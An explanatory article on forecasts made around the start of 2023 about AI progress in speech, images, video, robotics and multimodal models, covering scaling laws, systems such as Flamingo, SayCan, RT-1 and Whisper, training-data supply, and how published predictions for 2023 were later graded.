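# Forecasts of progress in audio, computer vision, robotics and multimodal models after the 2022 language model boom

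## What text, image, sound and robot models could do at the end of 2022

Around the turn of 2023, many AI researchers and commentators published forecasts of what machine learning would do next. Language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of text, had improved unusually fast in the boom of 2022, and many forecasters expected speech, vision, video and robotics to follow. That year began with a run of papers on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning and ended with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November. *Trends in AI January & Predictions for 2023*, by the search tool company Zeta Alpha, credited ChatGPT with taking language models mainstream. It described models that draw a picture from a written description as the most prominent development in computer vision that year.

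A forecast made that winter could concern a technical result, a product or wide use, and a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the others. For example, the research behind the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in December 2021, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), but the public did not get the model until 22 August 2022. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home, though that did not mean many people would.

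Published lists of predictions often mixed different kinds of forecast. *AI's Year in Review*, a news summary, highlights several by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. One was that the AI company DeepMind would train a successor about ten times the size of its model Gato. Another was that a large technology company would put over $1 billion into start-ups building artificial general intelligence.

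### Basic terms

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound or robot movements. By 2022 researchers in most modalities had adopted the same first step of cutting the data into small units, called tokens. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes Gato, a model that handled several modalities at once. The researchers cut text into pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and assigned each robot joint reading to one of 1,024 numbered steps.

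The tokens then go into a transformer, a type of neural network that relates every token in a sequence to the others. Engineers designed it for text, but the tokens don't have to be words. In the standard design, doubling the length of the sequence quadruples the computation needed to relate the tokens to one another, which is a drawback for sound and video.

Training consists of prediction. The model sees a sequence, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) so that the correct token becomes more probable. The loss measures how badly it does:

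loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Lower loss is better, and researchers usually report it on data they kept out of training. Reed and colleagues counted only text and actions in Gato's training loss, so Gato could describe pictures but never learned to produce them.

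Most image generators of 2022 used a different method, called diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the caption. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which reduces a 512 by 512 pixel picture from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. This compression is a large part of why it could run on home computers.

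A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. MATH, for example, contains about 12,000 middle-school and high-school mathematics problems.

### Text

ChatGPT could hold a conversation, draft an essay, explain a concept and write short programs, but it often made factual errors. OpenAI published no research paper on it and no figure for its training data, so Google's Minerva is a better measure of the state of the art. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Minerva was made by training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, further on scientific and mathematical text. PaLM had solved 8.8% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Minerva solved 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem, and 50.3% when it wrote 64 solutions and submitted the most common final answer. The second score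 was far above what entrants in a forecasting contest on MATH had expected.

Voting helps because a problem has many possible wrong answers and few right ones, so correct attempts are more likely to agree. Nearly 17 points of the headline figure came from these repeated attempts. Minerva reached 30.8% with the same method on 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) cautions that the benchmark checks only the final answer, so a solution with a faulty step can still count as correct.

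### Images and video

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from April 2022, relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to give a picture and its caption similar numerical summaries. One network turns the caption into the summary that a matching picture would have. A diffusion model turns that summary into a 64-by-64-pixel image, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) reports an FID of 10.39 for DALL-E 2, against about 28 for the first DALL-E a year earlier. FID measures image quality as a statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

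DALL-E 2 often mixed up the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, and it drew garbled letters when asked for a sign that says "deep learning". Ramesh and colleagues suspected the cause was the CLIP summary, which may record that a scene contains red, blue and cubes without recording which cube is which colour.

Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, had much the same trouble. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich as the project's leads. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns of illegible text, badly drawn faces and failure on "a red cube on top of a blue sphere". Stable Diffusion also processes its captions with part of CLIP, so these weaknesses may have a common cause. Image generation was still ahead of image understanding, which Zeta Alpha considered "far from solved".

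Video generation had barely begun. In the autumn of 2022, Meta showed Make-A-Video and Google showed Imagen Video, research systems that turned a sentence into a clip lasting a few seconds. Even a five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, which must show the same scene with consistent motion.

### Sound

Speech recognition was the most mature of the fields outside text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text, on collections of recordings from which it had seen no training examples. Whisper and an older model both got 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of people reading aloud. On other English recordings, including phone calls, meetings and regional accents, the older model averaged 29.3% errors and Whisper 12.8%. A model could therefore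 match human accuracy on LibriSpeech while failing on ordinary speech, so the benchmark no longer measured what users cared about.

Radford and colleagues also sent 25 recordings to professional transcription services. The four services that used only human transcribers beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. In other languages, Whisper's accuracy depended heavily on how much training data it had for each language, with the error rate halving for every sixteenfold increase.

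Generating sound is harder for a transformer, because one second of the audio used for Google's AudioLM contains 16,000 measurements. *ChatGPT is not all you need* (2023), a survey of generative models, attributes the difficulty of producing music directly as audio to this size. Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, dealt with it by using two kinds of token. Coarse tokens, at 25 per second, capture what someone is saying, while fine tokens, at 600 per second, capture the voice and the acoustics of the room. A model trained only on fine tokens kept the speaker's voice but produced incoherent speech.

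Given three seconds of speech from a speaker it had not been trained on, AudioLM could continue for seven more seconds in the same voice. Listeners asked to distinguish its continuations from real recordings were right 51.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This is strong evidence that the speech sounded real over seven seconds, but the test did not involve conversation or instructions, and listeners did not judge whether a longer passage would make sense. AudioLM could also continue piano recordings.

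### Robots and general-purpose agents

Gato, from May 2022, was a single network built to do many kinds of task. The same 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it scored over half of what a specialist program achieved. Training on so many tasks made it worse at some of them. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a version with the same design trained only on Atari did so on 44. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. But Gato could learn a new physical task from fairly little data. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, plus some simulated examples, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model that learned the task from scratch.

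Google's RT-1, from December 2022, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place water bottle upright", and sends commands three times a second to a wheeled robot with one arm. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) report more than 3,000 trials in office kitchens. The robot carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones. The new instructions recombined familiar actions and objects, so the 76% is weak evidence of how well the robot would perform an unfamiliar skill. With different counters or in another kitchen, success fell to 59%.

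RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, about one fifteen-thousandth as many as Minerva. Brohan and colleagues kept it small because a robot that has to act three times a second leaves the model less than a tenth of a second to compute each move, whereas a model answering a mathematics problem can take longer. Reed and colleagues limited Gato's size for the same reason.

### How much training data each field had

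| Field | System | Amount of training data | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Minerva | 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, plus over 100 billion tokens of general text from PaLM's training set | Web pages with formulas, scientific preprints |
| Images | DALL-E 2 | About 250 million captioned images for the generator, about 650 million for its CLIP model | Captioned images from the internet |
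| Images | Stable Diffusion | 2.3 billion captioned images | Public web pages |
| Speech recognition | Whisper | 680,000 hours with transcripts | The internet |
| Speech generation | AudioLM | 60,000 hours without transcripts | A public collection of English speech |
| Many tasks | Gato | 63 million recorded episodes of games and control tasks, plus text and images | Almost entirely simulation; 15,700 episodes from a real robot |
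| Robots | RT-1 | About 130,000 demonstrations | People demonstrating tasks on 13 robots over 17 months |

The datasets are measured in different units, but a rough comparison is possible. At 150 words a minute, Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio would contain about 6 billion words, a small fraction of the text available to Minerva. The gap between speech and robot data is far larger. Even if every RT-1 demonstration had lasted half a minute, they would total only about 1,100 hours.

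Robotics differs from the other fields in how its data was created. Text, captioned pictures and transcribed speech already existed online because people had put them there for other reasons. The volunteer organisation LAION built the collection behind Stable Diffusion by searching a public archive of the web for images with alt-text, the short description that web authors attach for blind readers and search engines. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group downloaded the images with about 300 small rented computers and used CLIP to discard pairs whose text did not fit the picture. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English text.

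Nobody had left robot demonstrations lying around in this way. Google's 13 robots produced, on average, about 20 demonstrations each per day.

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B, a dataset scraped from the web, contains 700 million duplicate images. It also reports that LAION issued a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs in 2024, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

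More data did not always help, either. Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 made worse pictures when its generator was also trained on CLIP's larger but noisier image collection. When Radford and colleagues increased Whisper's training audio from 54,000 hours to the full 680,000, its English error rate fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. They could not tell whether the models were too small to benefit or whether adding data was ceasing to help. The same increase still cut the error rate for other languages from 36.4% to 29.2%.

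Roboticists could substitute simulated practice or recordings from other robots for demonstrations on their own machines, and Brohan and colleagues tried both. Adding simulated practice raised RT-1's success with objects it had seen only in simulation from 23% to 87%, with almost no loss in its other skills. Adding 209,000 recordings of a different robot, a Kuka arm picking objects out of bins, raised RT-1's success at that task from 22% to 39%, though it scored zero when trained on the Kuka recordings alone.

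## Why progress in text was expected to spread

By the end of 2022, there were three main reasons to expect progress in text to spread to other fields, even those with far less data. In several modalities, researchers had found similar scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as models, data or computing power grow. Engineers had begun to use trained language models as parts of systems that interpreted pictures or directed robots. Researchers in different fields also increasingly used the same architecture and software, and often worked for the same companies.

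### Common scaling laws

If loss falls predictably with computing power in every modality, a company that improved its language models by spending more can expect to improve its image or video models the same way. This argument holds only if the loss in the other field follows a predictable curve, a lower loss makes the model more useful, and someone can supply the extra computing power and data.

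The broadest evidence for a predictable curve came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on images, videos, captioned images and mathematics problems, and compared them with earlier results for text. All the models learned by predicting the next token. The images were tiny, between 8 by 8 and 64 by 64 pixels, and the video collection contained only about 100 hours. The team did not test speech or robot movements.

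The same formula fitted the loss in each domain:

L(x) = L∞ + (x0/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, the amount of computation or the amount of data, whichever the engineers increase. The constant x0 sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how quickly the second term shrinks as x grows.

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes. Even a perfect model can't be sure which word follows "she opened the", because several would fit. The second term is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

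Henighan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. The best number of parameters grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.7 in every domain, a similarity the team had not expected. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger (10^0.7 ≈ 5) and trained on about twice as many tokens. However, the loss fell at quite different rates across domains.

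| Data | Exponent for best model size | Exponent for loss | Effect of ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.73 | 0.048 | Total loss falls by about 10% |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.64 | 0.19 | Reducible loss falls by 35% |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.75 | 0.16 | Reducible loss falls by 31% |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.65 | 0.10 | Reducible loss falls by 21% |
| Video | 0.71 | 0.14 | Reducible loss falls by 28% |
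| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.17 | Reducible loss falls by 32% |

The last column is calculated from the exponent for loss. For 32-by-32 images, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.10, or 0.79, a cut of about 21%. The factor is 10^−0.14, or 0.72, for video and 10^−0.048, or 0.90, for text.

The figures for text and images measure different things, so they do not show that images gain twice as much from extra computing power. The text figure describes total loss, because Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate the irreducible part for language, while the image figure describes only reducible loss. Measured by total loss, images gain far less. For a model trained with one petaflop-day of computation (a quadrillion operations per second for a day), the fitted formula gives a loss on a whole 32-by-32 picture of 6,806 irreducible units plus about 440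 reducible ones. Ten times the computing power lowers the 440 to about 350, which cuts the total by little more than 1%.

The comparison also changes if the formula for text includes an irreducible loss. Pearce and Song (2024) give two such fits in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, with exponents of 0.155 and 0.178. With these exponents, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss for text by 30% to 34%, more than for video. This change in the formula alone moves text from the slowest field in the table to one of the fastest.

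Even a fair comparison of percentages would not rank the fields by usefulness. A text token is a piece of a word, while a token in the small pictures is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. There is no fixed way to convert a fall in one loss into an equivalent fall in the other, or to convert either into an improvement in a product.

### How Chinchilla revised the rule for text

The 0.7 figure did not last for text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

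L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model must be trained on less data, and the best choice balances the two penalties. Three methods of estimation showed the best model size growing with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.46 to 0.50. Ten times the computing power is therefore best used to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much data.

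Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same amount of computation to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This was a single comparison at that scale, but a gain of more than seven points with no extra training computation is substantial.

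The team attributed the older figure partly to the way OpenAI's researchers had scheduled their training runs. Pearce and Song found a simpler cause, which was that the older study didn't count embedding parameters. These form the table that converts each token into numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five very small models and, from the same runs, got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

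Henighan and colleagues also left embedding parameters out of their counts of model size. Part of the agreement on an exponent of around 0.7 may therefore come from a shared method of counting rather than a shared law, although the effect could be smaller for images, which need smaller embedding tables. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data in other modalities, but they tested only text and computer code.

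Engineers still use Chinchilla's rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, as a reference point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers train many small models on far more data than that because small models are cheaper to run. Researchers are also still revising the Chinchilla formula for predicting loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that, in one set of training runs, predicted the loss of larger models with less than a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. It was barely more accurate in the most distant extrapolations.

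### Language models that receive pictures: Flamingo

Under the scaling argument, each field has to do its own work to improve. Reusing a language model could be faster. If a vision or robot system contains a language model, a better language model should improve the whole system without any new work on vision or robotics. This requires the language model's knowledge to be relevant to the new task and to remain usable when the model is connected to other components. Those components must also be good enough to use that knowledge.

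DeepMind's Flamingo, from April 2022, provided a test with pictures and video. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, built it around Chinchilla, which had appeared only a month earlier, and kept all of Chinchilla's parameters fixed. Flamingo works as follows:

1. A separate vision network, which the team had already trained to match pictures with captions, converts a picture into a grid of numerical features. For video, it does this for one frame per second.
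2. A small transformer condenses the features into 64 visual tokens, regardless of the size of the picture or the length of the video.
3. New layers between Chinchilla's existing ones combine the visual tokens with the text.
4. A gate multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(a), where a starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model at first behaves exactly like Chinchilla. Visual information enters gradually as training changes a.
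5. The complete model predicts the next piece of text. Training adjusts the new components and leaves the vision network and Chinchilla unchanged.

Flamingo was trained on about 2 billion captioned images, 27 million short videos and 43 million web pages containing text and pictures. Users could give it a new task by including a few worked examples in the prompt, as with a text model. With 32 examples, it beat the best specialised systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks. It scored 67.6% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The best specialised system scored 80.2%, but it had trained on 444,000 examples.

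Alayrac and colleagues built three versions of Flamingo with the same vision network and language models of 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. With 32 examples, their VQAv2 scores were 57.1%, 60.4% and 67.6%. This supports the reuse argument fairly directly, although the connecting layers grew along with the language models. The benefit did not appear on STAR, a benchmark of questions about video, where all three versions scored between 41% and 43%.

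The team also changed the smallest version one component at a time and compared its average score on five benchmarks, relative to the best published results. The unaltered model scored 70.7. When the researchers trained the language part from scratch, the score fell to 57.8. When they started from the trained language model but let its parameters change, it fell to 62.7, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from text. Removing the web pages from the training data had a larger effect, lowering the score to 53.4, so the results depended on the choice of visual data as well as on the trained language model.

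Flamingo inherited weaknesses as well as knowledge from its language model. Alayrac and colleagues suspected that patterns the language model had learned from text contributed to answers that the picture did not support. Flamingo also produced only text, so its success was evidence about understanding pictures and video but gave little reason to expect better image generation, speech or robot movement.

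### Language models that plan for robots: SayCan

A language model on its own has no information about what a robot can see or do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner when there is none in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tackled this problem at Google with a system called SayCan, which gives every skill in the robot's repertoire a score:

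score = p(skill is the right next step, given the instruction) × p(robot succeeds, given the current situation)

For each skill, the language model calculates how likely the skill's description is as the next line of a plan. A second network, trained by trial and error, estimates the skill's chance of success from the camera image. The robot then carries out the skill with the highest combined score.

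Suppose that someone has spilled a drink and the robot has no sponge in view. With invented numbers, three of its skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model's score is highest for picking up a sponge that isn't there, while the success estimate is highest for going to the table, which is easy but doesn't help much. "Find a sponge" has the highest product of the two scores, so SayCan adds it to the plan and scores all the skills again. Once the sponge is in view, picking it up is much more likely to succeed and becomes the next step. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

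Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

SayCan achieved those results with PaLM, the language model behind Minerva. When the team substituted FLAN, an older and smaller model, correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%. The robot and its skills had not changed, so the difference came from the language model. The team also borrowed a technique from text research, prompting PaLM to write a short explanation before choosing a skill. SayCan could then handle requests such as a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, though Ahn and colleagues reported only a few successful examples.

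After the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned correctly for all 21 requests that involved them, but the robot completed only 33%. Better planning could not have prevented the failures, which were in the physical handling. Ahn and colleagues considered the range and quality of the robot's skills the main bottleneck. Unreliable skills are a bigger problem in long tasks. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an eight-step plan succeeds only 43% of the time.

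### Shared architecture, people and money

If every field uses transformers, faster training software or a more stable design developed for text can also help the other fields. There was already good evidence that transformers work outside text. VentureBeat credits Google's Vision Transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens, with fulfilling a 2020 forecast that transformers would spread from language to vision. It also mentions transformers' success with audio and three-dimensional scans. The 2021 edition of the State of AI Report called the transformer a general-purpose architecture and included protein structure among its uses. Some adaptation was still necessary, as Henighan and colleagues found that images and mathematics worked best with much deeper and narrower networks than text did.

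Some researchers worked on both scaling studies and models that handled images or audio. Aditya Ramesh and Alec Radford advised on the captioned-image experiments in OpenAI's 2020 scaling study. Ramesh later led the paper on DALL-E 2, and Radford led the one on Whisper. At DeepMind, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Karen Simonyan worked on both the language model Chinchilla and Flamingo, a model that takes images and text as input. Published research also influenced work on images. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), a paper on image generation, says the scaling laws for language inspired vision researchers to try similar methods.

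Entering a new field could be cheap. Benaich and Hogarth reported that Stability AI's image model cost less than $600,000 to train. They also noted that Stability AI and Midjourney, both small and previously little known, had produced image generators comparable to those OpenAI and Google had released earlier the same year. This is good evidence that methods spread quickly once someone had shown they worked.

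But the different fields of AI also compete for resources. Most developers depended on Nvidia's chips, and a chip or engineer assigned to a language model is not available for video or robotics. ChatGPT's success could therefore attract money to AI as a whole while drawing computing power and staff away from other modalities. By the end of 2022 it was too early to tell which effect would be larger.

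### Gaps in the inference from text to other fields

Two fields can follow the same formula and improve at very different speeds. Halving the reducible loss takes about 140 times the computing power when the exponent is 0.14, as for video, and about 1,000 times when it is 0.10, as for 32-by-32 images. Larger pictures were also much harder to model. Henighan and colleagues' fits imply that reaching a reducible loss of one unit for a whole picture would take about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8 by 8 pixels, 17 billion at 16 by 16, and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32 by 32, far more than any foreseeable computer could supply. The team did not think practical tasks required such a perfect model. Still, success with tiny pictures was a poor guide to the computing power needed for full-size ones, let alone video.

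Henighan and colleagues noticed that their law for computing power, if extended far enough, predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows. At least one of the two trends must therefore break down before that point, but they did not know which.

The evidence also covered only part of what forecasters wanted to predict. The 2020 study included no diffusion models, so anyone who applied its results to Stable Diffusion's successors had to assume that those models would scale similarly. Researchers later filled some of the other gaps with scaling laws for mixed modalities, from 2023 on, and scaling studies in robotics.

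Forecasters also could not infer a model's practical ability from its loss curve. Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to predict pixels and trained them further to recognise objects in pictures. Recognition kept improving with model size even after the pixel-prediction loss had almost stopped falling. This was an encouraging result for building larger models, because the last small reductions in loss apparently contained useful information.

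Their work on captions had a similar problem. The largest models that turned text into pictures used only about 10% of the information in the caption, and the team estimated that doubling this share would take about 3 trillion parameters. Two years later DALL-E 2, which had a different design and far fewer parameters than that, drew convincing pictures from captions. The connection between loss and usefulness is even weaker for robots. A model can predict a human demonstrator's movements well on average and still fail, because one small error can make the gripper miss the cup.

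Finally, the improvements that scaling laws predict from more training data depend on enough data existing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the largest training sets with the total supply. The largest text dataset contained about 2 trillion words, out of an estimated 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text. If datasets kept growing at the same rate, developers would probably use up this supply between 2023 and 2027. The largest image dataset contained 3 billion images, out of an estimated 8 to 23 trillion. Epoch, the research group behind the estimates, gave a median date for running out of images of about 2039 by one method and 2046 by another.

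These figures suggested that image models had much more room to grow than language models. But Villalobos and colleagues were less confident about the image dates because researchers did not understand scaling laws for vision well. They also raised the possibility of cross-modal transfer, in which training on one modality improves performance in another. If it worked, a developer short of text could also train on images and recordings. In a later Epoch AI analysis, *Will we run out of data?*, the group concluded that high-quality text might last until 2028, instead of 2024 as it had first estimated.

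Robotics had no comparable stock of data. If Chinchilla's rule applied to robots, which nobody had shown, ten times the computing power would require about three times as many demonstrations as the 130,000 used to train RT-1. At their previous pace, Google's 13 robots would have needed about three more years to collect the additional ones.

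## What was predicted for 2023 and which obstacles were named

Most of the people who published forecasts for 2023 were researchers, journalists or investors, and few of them gave probabilities. Eyal, who led a language-processing team at the software company Gong, and a co-author came closest to predicting progress in every field at once. In *2023 Predictions*, they wrote that audio processing, computer vision and robotics would probably advance, and that multimodal models would develop too. They specified no benchmark or amount of improvement, so a slightly better speech recogniser would have counted as progress in audio.

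To grade a forecast fairly, a reader needs an event, a threshold and a deadline. Many forecasts that winter lacked at least one. In the Vox column *Think AI was impressive last year?*, Piper (2023) reported that experts expected another year of breakthroughs, a forecast that almost any year in AI would satisfy. Other forecasts were specific but very safe. When the conference organiser RE-WORK (2023) asked practitioners for predictions, Vivek Verma, a data scientist at Toyota Connected, expected an improved version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 during 2023. This was safe because Stability AI had moved from the first version to the second in about three months.

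### Video and 3D

Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, expected video to be a big focus in 2023. In Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in 2023 in AI*, published on 14 December 2022, he predicted that the technology would keep improving, "at least with shorter videos to start". He also thought that at some point that year people might no longer be able to tell whether a human or a computer had made a video.

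The second prediction was much bolder than the first, but Liang hedged it with "may" and did not say how long the video would be or who would judge it. A test like the one for AudioLM, in which listeners tried to pick out the real recording, would have made it possible to grade the prediction.

In January, Castella i Sapé (2023) set out Zeta Alpha's forecasts in *Trends in AI*. Zeta Alpha described video and 3D scenes as the natural next step for diffusion models but expected coherent long videos to take longer. It gave no date for either.

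Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a more precise prediction in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *Looking into 2023* (2023), he wrote that Runway, which already sold a nearly complete set of AI video-editing tools, would launch a tool for generating clips within the year, and it did. He also predicted that people would be able to make "compelling 3D assets and worlds" from text by the end of 2023, but he gave no clear threshold for success. He based the 3D forecast partly on the progress of friends at a start-up called Common Sense Machines. He had worked on a similar project himself and concluded that it was a couple of breakthroughs away.

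The cautious forecasts about video length held up for 2023. In MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024), Will Douglas Heaven described the previous winter's clips as distorted and jerky. He found the quality of clips from Runway's newer Gen-2 model striking, but they were still only a few seconds long.

### Sound

Benaich and Hogarth made the clearest forecast about sound. On 11 October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they predicted that generative audio tools would attract more than 100,000 developers by September 2023. The publishers have graded their own forecasts every year since 2018, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this one as a hit because the voice-generation companies ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai each claimed over a million users.

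The companies supplied these numbers themselves, and the numbers are for users rather than developers. But the forecast would be right if a tenth of either company's users were developers, so the grade is plausible but unproven.

The publishers graded a later forecast about music more generously. In October 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. They also counted this forecast as correct, partly because an AI song had reached number 27 in Germany, although that does not meet the threshold.

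### Multimodal models

In December 2022, Heikkilä and Heaven predicted in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI* that the next big thing in chatbots would be multimodal. A year later, the magazine judged the prediction correct because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini worked with text, images and audio. "Next big thing" is hard to measure, but the prediction would have been wrong if every leading chatbot had still accepted only text throughout 2023.

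The prediction was a closer call than its grade suggests. The investor Rob Toews had also speculated that GPT-4 might be multimodal. Toews (2023) acknowledged in *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?* that the version OpenAI released in March could not analyse images, and that the company did not announce one that could until later in the year.

Benaich and Hogarth's forecast of a larger successor to Gato was easier to grade because it specified a 10-billion-parameter multimodal model from DeepMind that used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The publishers later marked the forecast as a miss because they found no public research of this kind.

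The LessWrong forum post *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* was far more ambitious, predicting a successor to Gato with about a trillion parameters, trained with 10 to 100 times the computing power used for the language model GPT-3. Its author reasoned that a model able to do so many kinds of task would be more commercially useful than GPT-3 and so attract more investment. The author also expected cross-modal transfer to change the scaling laws somewhat.

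### Forecasts with probabilities

One forum user published forecasts with probabilities in March 2023 and graded them nine months later, when seven had been settled. The grading used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast came true, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

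| Forecast for the end of 2023 | Probability | Forecaster's verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or its successor can generate images | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft publish nothing about adding video to production-ready language models | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Every released language model that accepts audio first transcribes it into text | 90% | False | 0.81 |
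| Every released language model that accepts images processes the picture directly, not a caption of it | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| At least one public language model uses a quick look-up tool, such as web search | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| ChatGPT or its successor uses such a tool | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| No public product is designed to spend a user's money | 90% | True | 0.01 |

The average error is 0.16, and nearly three-quarters of the total error comes from the forecast about audio. Google's Gemini, announced in December, could take in sound without transcribing it. The forecaster explained that one exception disproves a claim about every model, and that a single large company had tried something already technically feasible.

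Whether the video forecast came true is debatable. The forecaster did not count Gemini because Google had admitted making its demonstration with still images and text prompts. But the forecast was about papers and press releases, and MIT Technology Review described Gemini a few weeks later as able to process video. If this forecast is counted as false, the Brier score rises to 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Seven forecasts are too few to judge someone's forecasting skill.

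### Robots

Zeta Alpha was the most openly sceptical about robots. It wrote that it would be surprised by "a massive breakthrough" before researchers had achieved extreme sample efficiency in simulation, meaning that a system needs very little practice to learn a task. Testing this forecast would require agreement on what counts as massive.

Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, was more optimistic. According to the firm, he predicted that DeepMind, Google Brain or OpenAI would "undertake efforts to build a foundation model for robotics". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, and Toews argued that these models had driven much of the recent progress in AI. He later judged his forecast correct, citing DeepMind's RoboCat, from June 2023, which could adapt to new tasks and robot arms with little extra training, and Google's RT-2, a vision-language-action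 model from July.

However, this forecast required only that someone make an effort. Gato and RT-1 already existed, so a generous judge could have called it correct before the year began. Toews counted RoboCat and RT-2 as a success, while the State of AI Report recorded a miss for the same year on its prediction of a 10-billion-parameter agent. The grades differed because the forecasts set different thresholds, and neither grade is much evidence of how well the robots worked.

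Toews also expected humanoid robots to attract attention, funding and talent, and several new projects to begin. He marked this as correct, citing Tesla's Optimus and a group of new start-ups. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that funding for humanoids would decline, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025, and the report marked the prediction as wrong. Funding is a poor measure of technical progress, though, and investors who forecast it are partly predicting what their own colleagues will do.

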